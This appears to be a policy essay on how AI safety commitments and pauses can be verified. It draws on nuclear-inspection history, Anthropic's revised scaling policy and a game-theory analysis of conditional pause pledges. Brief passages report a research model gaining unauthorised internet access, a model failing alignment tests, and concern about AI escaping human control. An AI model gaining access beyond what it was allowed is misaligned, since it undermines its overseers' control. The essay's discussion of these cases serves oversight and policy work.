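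Chip sales are probably the best starting point for checking completeness, because the auditor can subtract the declared chips from the total sold. Satellites and power data can then help find the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough that inspectors could realistically look into all of them. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

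Whistleblowers can help with nearly every gap, because a person may know about a run that left no visible sign. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In a 2016 case, three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. But a small hidden site employs few people, and a government can punish those who talk.

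Although a single photograph can prove that a declaration is incomplete, an auditor who searches and finds nothing cannot be certain that it is complete. A failed search is more reassuring when its methods are independent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden site and has three methods that would each find one half the time. If the methods are independent and all find nothing, the chance falls to about 1.4 per cent. If all three rely on the same clue, such as cooling towers, they are no better than one method, and the chance falls only to about 5 per cent.

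### Nuclear archaeology

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with undeclared production for decades. They want to know how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a country has made, since these are the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons and a country could hide some. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, worried that operating records wouldn't settle how much had been made. A team that knew a plant well could invent a consistent false history, and anyone could alter computer files without leaving a trace. Fetter therefore looked for evidence in the equipment.

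A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, tiny particles released as other uranium atoms split. Some of the neutrons instead hit permanent parts of the reactor, such as blocks of graphite, and turn trace elements there into radioactive forms that last for many thousands of years. One of these is calcium-41. As long as only a small share of the calcium has changed,

share converted ≈ σ × Φ,

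where σ measures how readily a calcium atom absorbs a neutron and Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre.

For ordinary calcium, σ is about 4 × 10^−25 square centimetres. A graphite reactor that has run for decades might have a Φ of 10^22, so about four in every thousand calcium atoms would have changed. After a single production cycle, the share would be about a hundredth of that. Inspectors would take samples at several dozen points, use a computer model to calculate the total number of neutrons, and then use that total to estimate how much plutonium the reactor could have made.

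Fetter thought the laboratory measurements could be accurate to a few per cent, but uncertainty about the reactor's design and operation would bring the error in the plutonium estimate to about 10 per cent. For a country that declared 1,000 kilograms, that is 100 kilograms either way, enough for several bombs. The method also doesn't show whether the neutrons made plutonium or tritium, another material used in weapons.

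Uranium is harder because the same kind of plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Fetter proposed measuring a rare form of uranium, U-234, in the waste. The ratio of U-235 to U-234 in the waste is 10 to 12 per cent higher if the plant made bomb material than if it made reactor fuel. But the amount of U-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent, so inspectors need to know where the ore came from. Some of the waste may also be missing, though hiding the waste from a tenth of US production would have meant hiding 100,000 tons.

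AI chips have no established equivalent of the graphite. The calcium in the graphite changes whether or not the operator keeps honest logs, but a chip's memory holds no lasting trace of past work unless the chip was designed to keep one, as Shavit proposed. An auditor looking for an old, undeclared training run therefore depends more on records than a nuclear inspector does.

### South Africa

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that October. Member states asked the agency to check that the declaration was complete. In a transcript published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, the inspector Demetrius Perricos recalled how thinking changed after Iraq and North Korea: "Correctness is not good enough, completeness is where we need to go."

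IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains that the rules required operators to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The records included electricity use since 1980. The inspectors compared the U-235 that had gone into the enrichment plants with the amount in the products and the waste, and found that the figures didn't match at either plant.

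One likely reason was that the operators had never measured the waste carefully, because it was worth so little. In 1,000 tonnes of waste, an error of only 0.01 percentage points in the U-235 content comes to 100 kilograms of U-235. The agency nevertheless reported in September 1992 that it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

South Africa's president announced only in March 1993 that the country had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. The next day, inspectors made their first visit to the factory where it had made most of the bombs. During the first investigation, the team had visited a military site in the Kalahari desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing. That finding was probably accurate, but South Africa had dug two shafts there for nuclear tests in the 1970s.

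The 1992 finding about the material still held up. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had melted down the bombs' uranium and returned it to its civilian nuclear organisation before the inspections began, so it was part of the declared stock. The inventory seems to have been complete, even though the history given for the material was not. Similarly, an AI developer could show an auditor every chip and model it has today without mentioning a model it had trained and deleted.

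South Africa had finished destroying most of the weapons programme's documents the day before the announcement. The inspectors used what was left, including logbooks for individual bombs, and interviewed people who had worked on the bombs. They also reviewed many thousands of records from the enrichment plant that had made the bomb material. This explained much of the mismatch at the plant, and the inspectors judged that the declared uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

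In January 1993, a US government report raised "serious questions" about South Africa's compliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*. In October, after the agency's second report, Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, still found an inventory difference of two bombs' worth of material. Even with a cooperative government and unusually good records, inspectors could say only that the declaration was consistent with the evidence.

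### North Korea

In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inspectors' samples showed that the plutonium didn't match the declared history of the fuel. It also didn't match the waste, although the two should have matched if they came from one campaign.

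The samples showed that something was wrong with the declaration, but not how much was missing. The agency could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". It asked to visit two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. According to a United Nations account, the United States had provided satellite images of two structures missing from the declaration. North Korea refused the visits, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and in April 1993 the agency's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement.

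Checking whether a declaration is correct can therefore expose an omission, because a false history has to agree with all the physical evidence to go undetected. An AI auditor might find a similar clue if a model's behaviour didn't match its declared training data. But the clue would only be a reason to investigate further, which the developer may not allow. Thirty years after North Korea's declaration, the IAEA (2022) still couldn't confirm that the country's declarations were correct and complete.

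Outside evidence has kept improving. In August 2026 the agency reported a new North Korean enrichment plant, which it had identified by comparing satellite images with photographs from state media (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA: North Korea builds new uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*, 2026). The agency can therefore learn about present activity that North Korea hasn't declared, but the questions about 1992 remain open.

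### When a halt is easier to check than a history

In South Africa, inspectors found it much easier to check that production of highly enriched uranium had stopped than to check past production. On a visit in 1992, they saw that workers had removed the machinery that made the uranium. They didn't reach a conclusion about how much the machinery had made until September 1993.

Diplomats have faced the same choice in their long discussions of a treaty to ban the production of plutonium and uranium for weapons. UNIDIR's *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process* (2024) explains that the 1995 mandate explicitly covers future production but allows states to raise past production during the talks. Countries with nuclear weapons generally prefer to ban only new production, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT) Fact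 Sheet* (2023).

That preference is weak evidence about which is easier to verify, since a ban on new production would also let those countries keep what they have. Secrecy about past production is a better reason to expect trouble with old stocks. Science & Global Security (2014) reported that every nuclear-armed state except the United States and Britain kept its past production secret. Even with full access to the reactors, a 10 per cent error on a stockpile of 100 tonnes would amount to 10 tonnes. At a plant that is supposed to be closed, inspectors don't need to know the earlier total, because any production is a violation.

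But a ban on future production is hard to verify. According to the Acronym Institute, the US government once concluded that meaningful verification of such a treaty was "not realistically possible". E-International Relations lists six problems that the United States wanted verification to address. The first is production at secret plants. Another is keeping material made before the ban out of the inspections, which means inspectors would still have to tell old material from new. Future production is therefore easier to verify than past production only at plants that inspectors already know about.

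AI could resemble this case if countries agreed to switch off all their large AI data centres. Inspectors at a known site could confirm that the power was off without classifying jobs or re-running training. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could also track new chips, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and only three make the fast memory they need. If that worked, inspectors would have to find hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. But to learn whether a country had secretly trained a model five years earlier, they would need to know where its chips had been, what the chips had done and who still had the weights.

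The comparison does not hold if the agreement limits training instead of stopping it, because inspectors would again have to add up chip-hours. It also does not hold if many chips are already hidden, because they could be used for secret training after the agreement as well as before it.

Even a verified halt might not last, because a government could switch its data centres back on. South Africa, by contrast, would have had to rebuild its dismantled enrichment machinery before making more bomb material.

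## Company promises to pause at capability thresholds

AI companies have rarely promised to stop at a fixed amount of computing power. Most of their promises depend on what a model can do, so an auditor can't check them by adding up chip-hours. Anthropic published the first detailed policy of this kind in 2023 and dropped the policy's central commitment, to pause if necessary, in February 2026.

### If-then commitments

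A developer promises that if a model has capability X, the company will delay the model's release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls this an if-then commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, and calls the capability that triggers it a tripwire.

In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model can do this must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them, and may release the model only if it can reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it, so it would probably have to pause as its models approached the tripwire.

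People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can support such a commitment because it promises safeguards, and people who doubt those capabilities will ever arrive can support it because they expect companies to do little more than run some tests.

The idea spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies set their own thresholds.

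Anyone can check whether a company published a framework on time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count twelve companies with frameworks by early 2026, so by their count at least four of the sixteen had none a year after the deadline. It is much harder to check whether a company with a framework would really pause.

### Why an ability is harder to audit than a quantity

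An auditor can count FLOP the same way every year, but a claim about a model's abilities depends on the test used. The best tests are often impossible to run. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment in which people without relevant expertise try to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Since nobody could allow that, researchers might instead give people similar laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe. These studies are slow and expensive, so in 2024 companies mostly used simpler tests, such as questions about biology.

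A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the harder task, so a failure is good evidence of safety, but a pass is much less informative. Anthropic (2026), explaining its change of policy, said its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

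The result also depends on how hard the tester tries, since a model may do better with different instructions, extra tools or a little more training. It may also do well only because it has memorised similar questions. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once the tripwire appears near in tests. But someone has to decide how large the buffer should be.

The developer usually runs the tests, and it has the most to lose from a bad result. If crossing a threshold means a pause or very expensive safeguards, the company has a reason not to declare it crossed. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy. If a model is so close to the threshold that each of five reasonable tests has an even chance of putting it over, and the results are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one test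 puts it under. A developer that chooses its test after seeing the results can report that one.

Developers also have to set thresholds before they know what future models will be like. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were mostly chatbots, and the policy left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Its staff would instead have to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This may lead to better assessments, but auditors have no agreed test to repeat.

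Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports.

### Anthropic's promise and its escape clause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. More capable models required stronger safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level, it would pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

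A footnote weakened this promise from the start. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. Anyone relying on the promise therefore had to predict the actions of Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic's own.

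The policy still affected what Anthropic did. The company says it developed better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, to meet its third safety level, ASL-3, whose safeguards it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version.

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also admitted some minor breaches that it found when it reviewed the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, the tests were not designed to show that models were below the threshold by the fixed safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses created much risk. The new policy extended the deadline to six months, to avoid rushed testing,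 and removed the fixed margin.

An outsider with Anthropic's records could easily confirm that the tests were three days late. The missing safety margin is harder to check, because Anthropic said its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence, and an auditor would have had the same difficulty.

### The argument over version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in the first group. It moved protection against theft by the most capable governments to the second, though it had previously planned to require this protection for more advanced models. It also made some promises that depend on its competitors' behaviour.

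Anthropic's main argument is that the danger from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, it says, that company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry, and the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone, citing a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable hackers was "currently not possible".

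Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Homer's Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. A promise to pause was similarly useful to outsiders because it was supposed to hold even when Anthropic would rather carry on.

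The argument depends on two judgements that no audit of Anthropic could settle. One is that rivals would continue much as before if Anthropic paused. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. The other is that Anthropic makes AI safer on balance by staying at the frontier. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field" but thinks the company's example has improved safety practices elsewhere. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it faced the choice it was worried about. It wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen".

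Critics accused the company of breaking its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". An earlier post with the same main title describes one of the abandoned commitments as a promise not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. The case resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, in which a government's policy influences people's decisions and the government then changes the policy.

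The escape clause is a partial defence, because Anthropic had said in writing that it might lower its safeguards. But Williams and Freund point out that the company gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding and didn't correct people who believed it was.

They reacted badly to the new policy at first, because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they became more positive after studying it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they feared that a company trying to use the escape clause would understate how much risk it was adding. They think it is better to be honest about a policy's limits than to retain promises the company won't follow. They still worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more about their models.

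Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it released very capable models. An auditor could check the spending in the company's accounts and the vote in its board minutes, without measuring what a model can do.

### A threshold that kept changing

Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0. One of the hardest problems was defining the point at which AI had automated AI research. Anthropic has repeatedly revised this threshold.

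| Version | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and AI that can dramatically speed up progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same idea, clarified to mean twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities and not twice the productivity of researchers |
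| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to even faster progress |

Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold. But it wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The models had reached the top of the available tests, so the judgement rested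 mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains what a doubling of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice the rate of progress, they would make two years' gains in one year, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

This number depends on two baselines. The first is the fastest progress Anthropic made over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, which an auditor could work out from old records. The second is the progress Anthropic would expect today without such help, which nobody can observe.

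The July revision also settled how to treat cases where AI speeds up research while other obstacles slow it down. If overall progress is steady or slowing, Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The public changelog shows outsiders how the wording has changed, but they still can't apply the test themselves.

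### Crossing the line by forecast

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models up to July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures.

A small disagreement about the baseline is enough to change whether Anthropic crossed the line. With the ninefold baseline from Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of 9^1.97, or about 76-fold, just under the 81-fold line. If a normal year had brought an eightfold gain instead, the same 76-fold gain would give a factor of log 76 ÷ log 8, or about 2.08, which is over the line of 2.

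METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Companies file a prospectus with the US securities regulator before selling shares. Anthropic said it based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. The safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model didn't seem to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

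Zinner also compared the filing with earlier versions. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. Forecasting helps with that problem, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished.

But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner notes that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. Readers know that Anthropic thinks it has met its threshold, but not which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

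Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards. Version 3.4 has no such general rule, though Anthropic says it may still choose to pause. At this threshold, it plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, and test its models more systematically for dangerous tendencies. In November, it said it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

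### Reports in place of a promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly replaced a promise about the future with regular reports on the present and recent past. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models and safeguards as of a stated date. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and describe any important departures from the practices in the previous report. An auditor can compare these statements with the company's records.

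According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report disclosed a gap in the company's classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. The company had promised to keep these safeguards working, but the promise gave outsiders no way to discover the gap.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are not hard commitments. One goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal system by 1 January 2027 that would find ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic says it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with reward programmes it had run between April and September. A goal with a deadline and a comparison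 is much easier to check than a capability threshold. However, Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

Outside reviewers have had varying access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For the later review of automated research, METR saw extensive private data and had the right to say whether redactions affected its findings.

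Anthropic must arrange a full review of this kind only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, demands one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that the Trust hadn't demanded one for the August report. It isn't clear whether any current model has crossed that threshold, because Anthropic's November decision was about models it hadn't yet built.

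Amodei has retained one very general promise to stop. He wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise has no threshold, so to check it, an outsider would have to find out what the company's leaders believe.

### OpenAI's compute pledge and its pauses

OpenAI's best-known safety promise, made in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to devote over four years 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. An auditor could check this promise by adding up chip-hours, but could not check a capability threshold that way.

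OpenAI didn't publish the figures needed to do so. In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, it disbanded the team it had set up for this research. Several people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), for Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, that it had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One source said the team was never told whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year or most of it at the end. The team would have been due about 4 per cent by the time it closed if OpenAI had spread the 20 per cent evenly over four years, but almost nothing if most of it was to come in the final year. Even a promise about computing needs a clear unit and a timetable before anyone can say the company has broken it.

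On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

These pauses are evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop, at least for a week or two, when something goes wrong. But outsiders had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of them. Someone watching its data centres from outside would have struggled to tell whether the chips had switched from training to inference. Sensors like Kimpson's might have confirmed the pauses, but only if OpenAI had let an auditor install them on all the relevant chips.

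OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The public could see that OpenAI hadn't released the model, but couldn't see the full test results or check whether OpenAI was still using it internally. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

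### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is very different from the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable.

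According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), the agreement does not specify how it would be enforced or what happens to a company that ignores it. Trump's adviser David Sacks said existing laws would punish negligent companies, but safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders.

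Amodei signed the agreement and called it only "a start". The companies' later pledge to hire outside auditors by 31 December is easier to check, because by January each company will either have hired them or not.

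## Pledges that depend on what others do

Anthropic dropped its 2023 pause commitment largely because its rivals might not stop. A developer with that worry can instead make a conditional pledge, a promise to act only if others verifiably do the same. For example, it could say, "We will pause for six months if OpenAI and Google verifiably pause for the same six months."

The condition in an if-then commitment concerns the developer's own model, so an auditor can test that model to find out whether the developer has to act. With a conditional pledge, the auditor needs evidence about every rival the pledge covers, and some may be in countries that would never let the auditor in. The auditor has to rule out secret training at all of those rivals before it can accuse the pledging company of breaking its word.

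### Anthropic's statement of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. In May, for example, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. If AI systems went on to design their own successors, people might lose control of them. Anthropic therefore thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development.

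The pledge is a single sentence near the end. Anthropic wrote that if systems existed for verifying that developers around the world had stopped or slowed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The pledge therefore applies only once somebody has built the verification systems and rivals have slowed or paused. The words "we expect" also make it a forecast, so Anthropic could carry on without breaking a promise even if both conditions were met.

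In the same piece, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The trigger in its own pledge is vague, because Anthropic didn't name the other developers or specify how much they would have to slow down. It also didn't specify what would end the pause or who would decide whether the conditions had been met. If OpenAI and Google cut their research computing by a fifth and DeepSeek carried on as before, Anthropic could argue either that this was enough or that it wasn't. But the company presented the statement as the start of a discussion and planned to invite governments, researchers and rivals to work on the missing details.

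### Three scenarios in the scaling policy

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific. The version that took effect on 8 July contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | Trigger | Promise | What ends the delay |
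|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and delay development and deployment as needed | Anthropic can make the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed | Anthropic catches up on safety |
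| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic doesn't promise a delay |

None of these is a promise to pause if others pause. They also don't cover the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, in which a careless rival keeps going. If Anthropic and a careless rival both have highly capable models, Anthropic could still choose to pause, but neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead and not all of its competitors are safe.

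Uncertainty can also release Anthropic from its pledge. The policy doesn't define "clear" or "strong" evidence. If Anthropic thought there was a 70 per cent chance that no rival was close, it could decide that its evidence wasn't clear and carry on. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

A rival can also end a delay by catching up. If Anthropic had a six-month lead and considered a lead of less than two months insignificant, it would have to wait at most four months.

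Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions hold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on risk assessments and the resulting development plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but doesn't review the substance of its decisions.

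Anthropic's November decision that it had met the automated-research threshold makes the first scenario more pressing. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could find out whether anyone there had assessed how close the competitors were, but would have a much harder time finding out whether that assessment was right.

### How everyone can keep the pledge while nobody pauses

Suppose two AI companies, Alpha and Beta, each pledge "I will pause if you pause". If both pause, both have kept their pledges. If Alpha pauses and Beta doesn't, Beta has broken its pledge. But if neither pauses, both have still kept their pledges, because neither company's condition was met. The pledges rule out only the outcomes in which one company pauses alone.

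An auditor could therefore find no violations after a year of all-out racing. The same is true if ten companies each promise to pause provided the other nine do, because any one of them can prevent the pause by refusing to join.

Verification alone doesn't break this deadlock. If Alpha and Beta each wait for monitors to confirm that the other has stopped training, perfect monitors will report to each that the other is still training.

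### When pausing is the better choice

Whether the companies can move from racing to pausing depends partly on what each would gain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic reason to prefer a joint pause: safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it. Suppose one company has the following payoffs.

| | The other company pauses | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
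| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company would pause if it were sure that the other would. Let p be the chance that the other company pauses. Pausing is then worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is at least as good when

4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

If p is 50 per cent, racing has the higher expected payoff, at 2.5 compared with 2 for pausing. If p is 80 per cent, pausing has the higher expected payoff, at 3.2 compared with 2.8 for racing. The payoff for each outcome is the same in both cases, so evidence that changes a company's belief about its rival can change its decision.

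Fast verification also limits how much a company loses by pausing alone, because it can find out and resume before it falls far behind. If that raises the payoff from pausing alone from 0 to 1.5, the expected payoff from pausing becomes 1.5 + 2.5p, and the required chance falls from two thirds to one third.

More rivals make a pause harder. Suppose one holdout would spoil it, and each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of pausing. The chance that all of them pause is 73 per cent with three rivals, which is high enough to justify pausing, but 66 per cent with four, which is just too low. A pause that made sense to four American companies might stop making sense if they also had to rely on a Chinese one.

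If racing alone pays 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, and pausing would be at least as good only if p were 2 or more, which is impossible. A company would race even if it were certain that its rival would pause, because 5 is more than 4. In a single round, no evidence about the rival's intentions can make pausing the better choice. If the companies face the choice repeatedly, the prospect of future cooperation can give them a reason to pause. A penalty of 2 for racing alone could also help, because it would reduce that payoff to 3 and restore the assurance game.

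Anthropic's description sounds more like the prisoner's dilemma. The company wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a developer that continues while others pause could take the lead.

The payoffs may also differ between companies. Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critique of letting the industry police itself. A joint pause could preserve Anthropic's lead, so Anthropic might value the pause at 4 while a fifth-place company valued it at 1. If the other payoffs in the table stayed the same, the fifth-place company would race whatever the others did.

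### Breaking the deadlock

With a common start date, nobody has to go first. Each company could sign an agreement to pause on 1 March, provided that all the others had signed by 1 February. The condition would then depend on signatures, which everyone could check before the pause began. The companies would still have to trust each other to stop on 1 March, so they would need monitors that could report within days.

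Small reciprocal steps limit what a company can lose by going first. In the assurance game, a company that pauses alone gets a payoff 2 points lower than it would in a race. If it slows down in ten equal steps and waits for its rival to match each one, it risks only about 0.2 points at a time.

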